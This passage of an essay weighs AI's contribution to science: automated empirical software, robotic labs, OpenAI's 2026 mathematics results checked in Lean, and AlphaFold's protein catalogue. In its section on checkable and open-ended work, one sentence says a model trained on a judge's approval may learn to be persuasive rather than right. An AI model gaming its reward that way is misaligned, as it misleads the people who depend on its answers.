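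### Google's Empirical Research Assistance

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is built for a narrower job, which makes its results easier to trust. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on problems where a computer can score the answer. People supply the problem, the data and the scoring rule. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to try to raise the score. The system mostly revises the best programs so far, but it keeps returning to neglected ones in case a weaker start leads to a better program. The score usually stops improving after 300 to 1,000 attempts. Aygün and colleagues say the system cuts the time to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days.

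One problem was combining measurements of single cells from different laboratories. Each laboratory's equipment affects the data differently, and the software has to remove those effects without removing real biological differences. Of 87 programs that ERA wrote for this, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the best published method. The team had developed the programs on separate data, so ERA hadn't just fitted them to the test data.

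The source of the ideas made a large difference. When the team asked ERA to combine two existing methods, 29 of 55 combinations beat the leaderboard, compared with only one of 12 when the ideas came from AI co-scientist, a Google system for generating hypotheses. The best program also combined methods, applying one published method to data that another had cleaned. This fits the view that new ideas are largely combinations of old ones. It also means that much of ERA's success depends on methods that people had invented.

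ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its average error score was 26, against 29 for the combined forecast coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. This is impressive, but ERA made its forecasts in retrospect, while the other teams submitted theirs week by week. The claim that 14 of its strategies beat the CDC's forecast rests on only three weeks of forecasts. With dozens of strategies compared, a few of the 14 may have done better by luck.

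A program scored ERA's work, whereas a reviewer judged the AI Scientist's. Using a scoring program removes the incentive to write a persuasive paper about a weak result, but it works only where people have agreed on a good score. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive model from genuine discovery, which involves reasoning about theories and causes. For example, a program can forecast hospital admissions very well without anyone learning why a wave of infections ended when it did.

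### The A-Lab and the counting of discoveries

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, runs day and night. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and software uses the results to plan the next experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the team, led by Gerbrand Ceder, once attached a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button. If a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out at night and the robots can't fix it, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to solve the problem. People also decide what to look for. Sisson puts the laboratory's speed at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher, but this figure covers only running experiments.

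In 2023 Ceder's team reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products one by one and concluded that none was a new material.

Their main objection is about what counts as a different material. The A-Lab tried to make computer-predicted compounds in which each kind of atom has its own fixed place, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same places at random, and many of the predicted compounds were already known in this disordered form. The two forms can be hard to tell apart using X-rays of a powder, particularly when software does the analysis, so an automated lab set up to look for the ordered compound may well report finding it even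 when the sample is disordered.

In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge the concerns about identifying the structures and about novelty, and they replace "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title. The robots did make materials, and a laboratory that can work out how to make a requested compound is useful even if the compound is already known. But the count of discoveries fell from dozens to possibly none, even though the samples were the same.

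Adam's six known genes raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A machine checks novelty against its database, so a known result that is missing from the database counts as a discovery. The AI Scientist's literature search has this weakness too, since an old idea in unfamiliar words may look new. Measuring whether research productivity is rising therefore requires checking the results as well as counting them, and checking still takes an expert's time.

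### More papers, and fewer topics

None of these systems has yet produced enough to affect science as a whole, but ordinary scientists using AI have. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers dating back to 1980. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and compared the people who wrote them with other scientists. The AI users published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

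The results were less encouraging for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues mapped papers by subject, placing similar ones close together, and measured how much ground a set of papers covered. AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than the others. Papers that followed up the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less than follow-ups to a non-AI paper did. The range of subjects probably narrowed because AI methods need plenty of data, which draws scientists to subjects that already have it.

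The figures for individual scientists probably overstate AI's benefit to them, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may have adopted it first. The narrowing is small, and most of the papers predate chatbots. But the narrowing matters when judging how complete a field is, because overlapping searches make the field look more finished than it is.

Language models have a more direct effect on output. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied about two million preprints, papers that scientists post online before review. They estimated from the wording of the abstracts when each author began writing with a language model, then compared the author's output before and after with that of people who hadn't started. Output rose by about a third on the server that physicists and computer scientists use, and by more than half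 on those for biology and the social sciences. The gains were largest for researchers in Asia, many of whom write English as a second language, so some of the increase surely comes from work that good scientists had been slow to write up.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good writing has become a worse guide to good research. More complex prose went with a higher chance of journal publication in papers written without a language model, but a lower chance in papers written with one. Authors who used language models also cited a wider range of earlier work, which is some evidence against a general narrowing.

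Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *Could AI Slow Science?*, argue that more papers need not mean more progress and could even mean less. The number of papers has grown enormously for a century, yet by many measures progress has not sped up. They infer that producing papers was never the bottleneck. Scientists' attention is like a toll booth, where adding lanes to the road before it only widens the queue. A community can absorb only so many new ideas, and a flood of papers makes it harder for an unfamiliar one to get noticed. AI also makes certain mistakes easier to make. They had earlier found hundreds of papers with overstated results because information about the test answers had leaked into the training data.

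They also worry that accurate predictions from AI could weaken the search for understanding. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding more small circles to the orbits. A modern AI model could have improved those predictions further and left them with less reason to look for a better theory. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that if a machine does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities may train fewer students, eventually leaving too few experts to notice when the machines are wrong.

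Even if progress depends on the best papers and not on the average one, somebody has to find the best ones. Machines can help check research as well as produce it. Luo and colleagues' auditing program did fairly well once it had the logs, and requiring researchers to publish them would add little work. ERA's scoring rule threw out thousands of bad programs without anyone having to look at them. In fields where such checks exist, extra output can lead quite directly to extra progress. Elsewhere Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right, at least for now, since Eve produced more than 1,900 hypotheses that nobody has tested yet.

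## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results: discovery when answers are cheap to check

Eve has a backlog of hypotheses to test because yeast grows slowly. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, because a computer can check a finished proof. If quick checking lets extra output turn into progress, the effect should be clearest in mathematics, as it was in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On 6 October, while the model was still unreleased, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

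TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, one copy of the model working without a break could have produced 372 results in under seven weeks, not counting time spent on failed attempts.

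The success rate was only about 9% (372 of 4,000). A low rate matters little when a failed attempt takes some computing time, but it matters a great deal for new medicines, where a failed attempt takes years.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof assistant Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three withdrawn papers did not come with Lean code.

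### What Lean checks

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. It includes every step, even those that mathematicians leave out of an ordinary paper because an expert reader can fill them in. To produce a formal proof in Lean, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem.

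Checking proofs in Lean shortens the research cycle in two ways. A human referee may need months to check a difficult paper, whereas Lean can often do it in minutes or hours, so a model can try, fail and try again without waiting for a referee. Other researchers can also build on the theorem without rereading the proof. Mathematicians have long had to take much of each other's work on trust, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

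Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a natural-looking Lean version that is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a properly written statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

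For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered more.

Even the statement of a theorem can be hard to check. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions behind its statement run to about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof works, since a badly wrong version of the theorem would probably be false and so have no proof.

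Checking also takes computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is still quicker and less expensive than most laboratory work.

### One proof that settled three conjectures

Waves can meet at a point and become extremely intense there. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is that the most extreme focusing of this kind can't last.

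A thin shell of sound, one metre in radius and one millimetre thick, collapses towards its centre. When its radius has shrunk to r metres, the wave is 1/r times its original height, so near the centre it is about 1,000 times as high. Mathematicians measure how concentrated a wave is by adding up some power of its height over all of space, and in three dimensions the critical power is the cube. The cube of the height grows as 1/r³ while the volume of the shell shrinks as r², so the total grows as 1/r and peaks at about 1,000 times its starting value. But its average over the whole collapse is only about 7 times the starting value (the natural logarithm of 1,000), because the wave is near the centre only briefly.

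If the conjecture is true, no arrangement of waves does much worse than this. The average would always grow more slowly than any fixed power of the ratio between the two lengths (1,000 here).

*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) recounts that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved Sogge's conjecture for waves in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, 35 years after Sogge posed it. The key idea was a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof formalized in Lean the next day.

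Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implies two other central conjectures, so the proof settled those too. One is Elias Stein's restriction conjecture, which limits how much waves can concentrate when their frequencies all lie on a curved surface such as a sphere.

The Kakeya conjecture concerns regions that contain a needle of length one pointing in every direction. Such a region can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still have full dimension, meaning that as the cubes used to cover it shrink, the number needed grows almost as fast as for a solid block. The conjecture is connected to waves because a narrow beam travels along a needle-shaped path. If the needles fitted into too small a region, beams sent along them would overlap heavily for a long time, which local smoothing rules out. The three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Joshua Zahl proved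 only in 2025, is now a special case of the model's result.

A discovery can also reopen questions. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the model disproved the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October. Lean confirmed the disproof a day later. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, and computer scientists believed that any method's running time must also grow exponentially with n. Hundreds of papers had relied on this to argue that other problems, in fields from databases to computational biology, are slow to solve, and those arguments now rest on a false premise. The disproof therefore closed one question and may have reopened hundreds, whereas the local smoothing result closed three. In the toy model from the first section, a field can be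 finished only if each discovery opens fewer than one new question on average, and October's results don't settle whether mathematics meets that condition.

### The queue for understanding

If a specialist needed a month to understand each of the 722 manuscripts, the full set would take about 60 years of specialists' time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company has asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organising groups to work out what the new results mean. Two of the three experts leading the work on the exponential time hypothesis had helped to propose it.

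The way these proofs are written adds to the delay. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, who works in the field, writes that one proof paper spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial step, deep in its fourth section, as if it were obvious. Yuen notes that there is a Lean proof, but "that doesn't give me any understanding." By November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

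A lack of human understanding may not slow discovery, because a model can use a theorem in Lean whether or not any person understands it. But Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask for answers and leave the explanations to someone else. If Cohn is right, human understanding can limit discovery for as long as people choose the questions and put the answers to use.

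Formal libraries face a similar danger, because one badly chosen definition can affect everything built on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI and call it remarkably good at proving theorems, but they warn that a poorly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

Review is slow even for a result that Lean has confirmed. The three experts on the exponential time hypothesis wrote in an open letter that their involvement doesn't certify the disproof, as 张 reports. They want careful, independent scrutiny, and they want other researchers to be able to reconstruct, question and build on the argument. OpenAI has held back the AI-generated proofs of its results in quantum field theory for now, on the advice of a team led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. It has also promised to fund workshops and conferences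 on understanding major results produced by AI, but these will take up the same specialists' time.

### Checkable and open-ended work

How much of this carries over to other research depends on how many tasks have a checker like Lean. AI may be improving faster on these tasks than on open-ended ones, where nobody can state exactly what counts as success. If so, its record in mathematics is a poor guide to its performance in most other research. In a conversation that OpenAI hosted in March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao and the company's research chief Mark Chen discussed how AI could help with less prominent mathematical problems, especially where verification is strong.

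The way developers train models is one reason to expect a gap. Developers can let a model attempt a checkable problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. Nobody has such a test for whether a disease mechanism is worth studying or whether an odd measurement deserves a second look. Developers can instead reward answers that a judge likes, but then the model may learn to be persuasive rather than right.

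The best reply is that a problem with a checkable answer can still demand open-ended thinking. Lean can check a finished proof of local smoothing, but it can't rate the half-formed idea of introducing a new equation. The model had to find a promising approach before there was any way to check whether it worked. Finding such approaches is a large part of what people mean by creativity, and the skill may well carry over to problems without a final check. In the conversation that OpenAI hosted, Tao and Chen also said that frontier research still depended on human creativity and judgement, though the part about creativity already looks dated.

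The reply shows that checkable work need not be routine. It shows less about judgement, because the model was working on problems that had already been stated precisely, and mathematicians had considered many of these problems important for decades. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that still lists identifying promising questions among the tasks for which human expertise is essential.

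In empirical science, there is a further difficulty: the answer may not be in any existing records. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a proposal from MICDE at the University of Michigan for a public registry of scientific problems, distinguishes advances that a strong enough intelligence could make using existing papers, data and computation from advances that need new experiments or observations. Nobody has yet sorted scientific problems into these two groups. Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome in existing papers, but confirming it still required testing in patients. October's mathematics results are a fair guide to how fast machines might find such links, but they are a poor guide to how fast anyone can confirm them.

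One of the model's results illustrates the difference. In September it proved that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory, and the proof was formally verified four weeks later. The proof can't establish that real quarks obey the theory, which physicists had learned long before from particle accelerator experiments.

### Why faster proving does not finish mathematics

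After the Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede asked in *After Math* (2026) whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because although computers beat every human at chess, nobody has proved whether perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

A theorem rules out a complete solution of mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any fixed set of axioms that is free of contradictions, covers ordinary arithmetic and allows a computer to check proofs, there is some statement about whole numbers that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms.

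Gödel encoded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about proofs. He then constructed a statement, G, that is equivalent to "G has no proof from these axioms". If G had a proof, it would be false, and the axioms would have led to a falsehood. So if the axioms lead only to truths, G has no proof, which makes it true. Its denial is then false and has no proof either. Mathematicians can add G as a new axiom, but the larger set of axioms has an unprovable statement of its own, which a faster computer couldn't prove from those axioms either.

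Most mathematicians rarely run into such statements in their own work. The endless supply of new questions is a more practical obstacle. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in papers dated 4 December 2026, argues that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture was that any space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure, which determines which curves and surfaces in the space count as smooth. In a public run of the code, Lean accepted the proof of one exception, an "exotic" sphere. Its existence raises the question of how many there are. OpenAI's answer in the papers is that there are infinitely many, which Lean did not check, and this leaves mathematicians to ask how to tell them apart.

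Neither obstacle applies directly to empirical science. Gödel's theorem limits what people can derive from axioms, but a scientist who can't derive an answer can often measure it. Physicists could have a complete set of laws even if some consequences of those laws had no proof. These obstacles are a bigger problem for completeness of explanation, because some questions about what a system will eventually do may have no derivable answer. This worry is related to Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility.

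Mathematicians can always raise new questions by defining new objects, but physicists can't add a particle to the world by defining one. Nature may still contain endlessly many important things to discover, but the endlessness of mathematics is not evidence that it does. Engineers and chemists do add new things to the world, including materials and modified organisms, and each raises questions that only an experiment can answer. Many of those questions, though, will be trivial.

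## AlphaFold: one scientific question answered for almost every known protein

Proteins carry out many of the tasks in living cells, from digesting food to fighting infection. Each protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists spent half a century finding these shapes one at a time. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted many of them about as accurately as experiments measure them. Biologists now have predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which makes AlphaFold one of the best examples of machines completing part of an empirical science.

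### From a chain to a shape

Biologists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but finding its shape is much harder. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), an economic study of AlphaFold's effects, reports that a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Any stage can fail, and some proteins never form a usable crystal. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that in 2021 only 35% of human proteins matched any entry in the public archive of structures, and many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

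Trying every possible shape on a computer would take too long. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Simulating the forces that fold a protein is also too slow for most purposes.

AlphaFold 2 gets around this by using evidence from evolution, as *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes. The program first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain, as *Starting at Go* explains. For example, if a bulky amino acid replaces a small one, an amino acid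 touching it may have to become smaller to make room.

The program then works with two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other describes how each pair of amino acids in the protein is related in space. A neural network passes information back and forth between the tables in 48 rounds. The spatial relationships have to fit a single shape. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C, so the network adjusts pairs in groups of three.

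Next, the program builds the shape. Every amino acid starts as a loose piece at the same point, and the network moves and turns the pieces until they form a folded chain. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it, and gives each amino acid's position a confidence score.

DeepMind trained the network to predict structures that experimenters had already found, adjusting it to reduce its errors. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on those and the experimental structures.

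A contest called CASP has tested such programs every two years since 1994, using structures that experimenters have found but not yet released. Until 2016 the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100, and the judges treated a score of 90 as matching the accuracy of an experiment. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Its median error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), written by people who helped judge the contest, calls the result astonishing. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on about 3,100 newer protein chains that had no close relative in the training data.

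DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and a year later extended the set to nearly every protein in UniProt, the standard catalogue of sequences. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now holds more than 260 million. Whether that is "almost every known protein" depends on which list of sequences is used. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes the ESM Atlas, which the research institute Biohub released in May 2026. The atlas covers 6.8 billion sequences, many of them from soil and seawater, and includes predicted structures for 1.1 billion. AlphaFold's database would cover about 4% of a list that long.

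### Fifty years of structures to learn from

AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures that biologists had been putting in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 13 structures in 1976, 507 in 1990 and 28,680 in 2004. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure to publish it. By the time of AlphaFold 2, the archive covered about 100,000 different proteins. At $100,000 each, that is around $10 billion worth of experiments, all in one format and all answering the same question.

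The program also needed cheap DNA sequencing, which supplied the sequences of related proteins, and CASP, which kept developers from fooling themselves about how well their methods worked. This strongly supports the premise that knowledge builds on knowledge. It is also a reason not to expect the same jump in every field, since the sudden advance of 2020 drew on decades of slow work by people.

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads DeepMind's science programme, says proteins were suitable for AI because the problem had a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and plenty of data. Materials science comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. DeepMind's GNoME program learned from about 20,000 stable materials that experimenters had found and 28,000 more from conventional computation, then proposed 380,000 new ones as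 the most stable. Because physicists know the laws of quantum chemistry, computers can generate extra training examples. But someone still has to make the materials and, as with the A-Lab's compounds, check that they match the prediction.

Genetics has an enormous archive of sequences but far fewer measurements of what each change in a sequence does. Brain science is much further behind. Kohli describes a project that used more than a petabyte of images to map a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice. A program that learned from brains as AlphaFold learned from proteins would need many thousands of such maps, preferably of whole brains. Robotic laboratories may contribute more by filling such archives than by testing one hypothesis at a time, though someone would first have to choose a measurement worth repeating 100,000 times.

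### What a single shape leaves out

DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team by August 2026, when Randolph asked in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* whether the work was finished. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, wasn't surprised, because the team had done what it set out to do. But he also said that several related problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet."

One of these problems is that many proteins switch between shapes as they work, whereas AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single default shape. A biologist may need to know the shape a protein takes when a drug is attached to it, or in acidic surroundings. The default shape can also contain mistakes. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place.

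Other stretches of protein, called disordered regions, have no fixed shape, so even a better program couldn't describe them with a single structure. In *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains*, Lau, Bordin and colleagues (2024) found that up to 30% of the protein chain in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, lies outside any compact unit, compared with about 10% in bacteria. Not all of this is disordered, but it gives an idea of how much a catalogue of compact shapes can leave out.

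Proteins also work together, and AlphaFold's successors have made the most progress in predicting how they do so. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit with each other and with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that DeepMind launched, announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of proteins with drug-like molecules attached. ESMFold2, the program behind the ESM Atlas, also beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting complexes. Biohub used it to design antibodies and other proteins, and a high proportion of them worked in the laboratory.

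The catalogue of protein complexes is still small. A large project that EMBL-EBI added in September 2026 examined the proteins of 2,812 viruses and produced about 8,000 high-confidence pairs, or roughly three per virus. The roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes alone allow about 200 million pairs, nearly as many as there are single proteins in AlphaFold's database. Most of those pairs never meet in a cell, but researchers still have to find out which ones do.

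DeepMind's AlphaMissense predicts whether a mutation that swaps one amino acid for another is likely to be harmless or to cause disease, and Kohli reports that it does this better than other programs. Its predictions are useful to a doctor reading a patient's genome, but they don't explain how a mutation causes disease. A protein's function is even harder to predict. When Lau and colleagues used software to predict what thousands of newly found protein parts do, it gave a confident answer for only about a fifth of them. Even with a nearly complete catalogue of protein shapes, much about what proteins do and how mutations cause disease therefore remains unexplained.

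### Whether the answer opened other questions

Kohli's team looks for what it calls "root node" problems, whose solution would make it possible to work on many others. Protein structure was meant to be one, and solving it has clearly helped with some of them. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli had found that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilization, but she didn't know how it recognizes sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea.

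To see whether this happened on a large scale, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structures were already in the archive in July 2021 with proteins whose structures were not. AlphaFold revealed little about the first group but a great deal about the second. They followed about 547,000 well-documented proteins from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that only reported structures. Before 2021, the number of papers grew at similar rates for both groups. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% in 2024 alone. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, so AlphaFold probably caused the increase.

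The effect is real but modest for science as a whole. The solved proteins were 8% of the total, but each had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one, so the two groups had roughly equal shares of the research. A rise of about 20% in one group's papers is a rise of about 10% overall. The rise could be smaller, because some researchers may have switched from one group to the other.

Experimenters kept depositing structures at the same rate or slightly faster after AlphaFold, and many used its predictions as a starting guess when interpreting their X-ray patterns. By early 2024, among structures that were solved from a starting guess and had no close relative in the archive, more than half used an AlphaFold prediction. Hill and Stein acknowledge that some experimenters may be continuing out of habit, but journals, including leading ones, still publish the results.

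A second study, *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), gives a larger figure. It found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than others in structural biology. Google DeepMind (2025), which supported the study, cites this result as evidence of AlphaFold's impact. The two studies' results may be compatible. AlphaFold's users accounted for 16% of the papers in the second study. If they also accounted for 16% of deposits, 45% more from them would add only about 7% to the total, which a noisy count could easily hide. But productive researchers may also have been the first to adopt AlphaFold, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge they can't rule out. The increases in the number of papers were much smaller, at 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories.

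Hill and Stein found no shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures in early laboratory tests for possible drugs. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work private. Most likely, a structure alone isn't enough to begin this work. Researchers also need to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which they are only now finding out.

### How complete is the catalogue of folds?

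Proteins with very different sequences can share a fold, the overall arrangement of the spirals and strands in a protein's core. A long protein may have several domains, parts that fold separately, each with its own fold. Folds are useful for thinking about whether science could be completed because biologists have tried for decades to estimate how many are left to find.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is a simple way to judge how complete a catalogue is:

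chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations

Suppose biologists have classified 10,000 domains, and 50 of the folds have turned up only once. The chance that the next domain has a new fold is then about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. This is the chance that a domain picked at random from the 10,000 has a fold that none of the others have. The next domain is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 10,000 domains instead of 9,999.

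The estimate gives the chance that the next domain examined has a new fold, but it doesn't show how many folds are left to find. A 0.5% chance could come from 50 missing folds that each account for one domain in 10,000, or from 5,000 that each account for one in a million.

Before AlphaFold, new folds had become so rare that the set of known folds looked nearly complete. *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes* reports that, among the first structures solved for each protein family, the share with a new fold fell from 75% in 1990 to 17% in 2005. *The CATH Hierarchy Revisited* puts the share at about 1% for all the non-identical structures that ordinary laboratories solved in 2004. *Fishing With (Proto)Net* (2003) cites estimates of between 700 and 2,000 folds in total, and *Exploration of Uncharted Regions of the Protein Universe* (2009) argues that the known repertoire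 was reaching a plateau.

Evidence already suggested that the answer depended on where biologists looked. Roche and Brüls (2015), in *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty*, found new folds in only 2.6% of all families that had recently gained a first structure, but in 36% of newly defined families. They still expected few new folds from poorly studied microbes, because most of those microbes' proteins belonged to known families.

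Lau and colleagues then searched AlphaFold's database and found about 365 million domains. Nearly 80% of the domains they compared resembled known ones. Among the rest, they identified 7,427 groups that seem well folded but match no known fold, and another 6,433 with highly repetitive shapes, including a propeller with 11 blades. *Piecing Together the History of Protein Folds From a Fragmented Evolutionary Record* gives between about 4,000 and 6,600 fold types in experimental structures, depending on the classification. If most of the candidates are real, this one computer search found about as many fold types as 50 years of experiments.

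Some of the 7,427 groups probably aren't real new folds. AlphaFold may have predicted the wrong shape, there is no sharp line between a new fold and a distorted old one, and more than a quarter of the groups are based on a single sequence. But even if only a tenth are real, that is more than 700 new folds, as many as the lowest early estimate for all of nature.

The old figures were right about the chance that the next structure from an ordinary laboratory would have a new fold. The mistake was to treat a low chance as a sign that few folds were left, when thousands of rare ones could still be missing. The sample was also skewed, because laboratories favoured proteins that mattered to medicine, formed crystals and came from organisms that are easy to grow. Structures were also easier to solve if they resembled one already in the archive. The Good–Turing estimate is reliable only if the next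 item comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and AlphaFold's predictions covered a much wider range of proteins.

How much appears new also depends on how finely biologists sort the domains. When Lau and colleagues grouped 324 million of their domains by similarity of sequence instead of shape, about 81 million were each in a group of their own. The Good–Turing estimate is then 81/324, so about one in four new domains from the same source would start a new sequence group, even if most had familiar shapes.

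AlphaFold has its own blind spots. It was trained on the archive, so it may do worse on shapes unlike any that experimenters have found, and the version of the database that Lau and colleagues searched left out viruses and very long proteins. Most proteins in the ESM Atlas come from environments that AlphaFold's database doesn't cover, so the atlas offers a new sample. If biologists find few new folds there, that will be better evidence that the catalogue is nearly complete than the old plateau was. But ESMFold2 may have trouble with the same unusual proteins. The biologist Martin Steinegger, whose team found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at them, told Callaway and Naddaf that the biggest question about the new version was how well it would handle them.

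## New medicines: discovery when tests take years

A protein's shape can help chemists design a drug, but only tests in people can show whether the drug makes patients better, and those tests take years. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can often check a finished proof within hours.

### From target to approval

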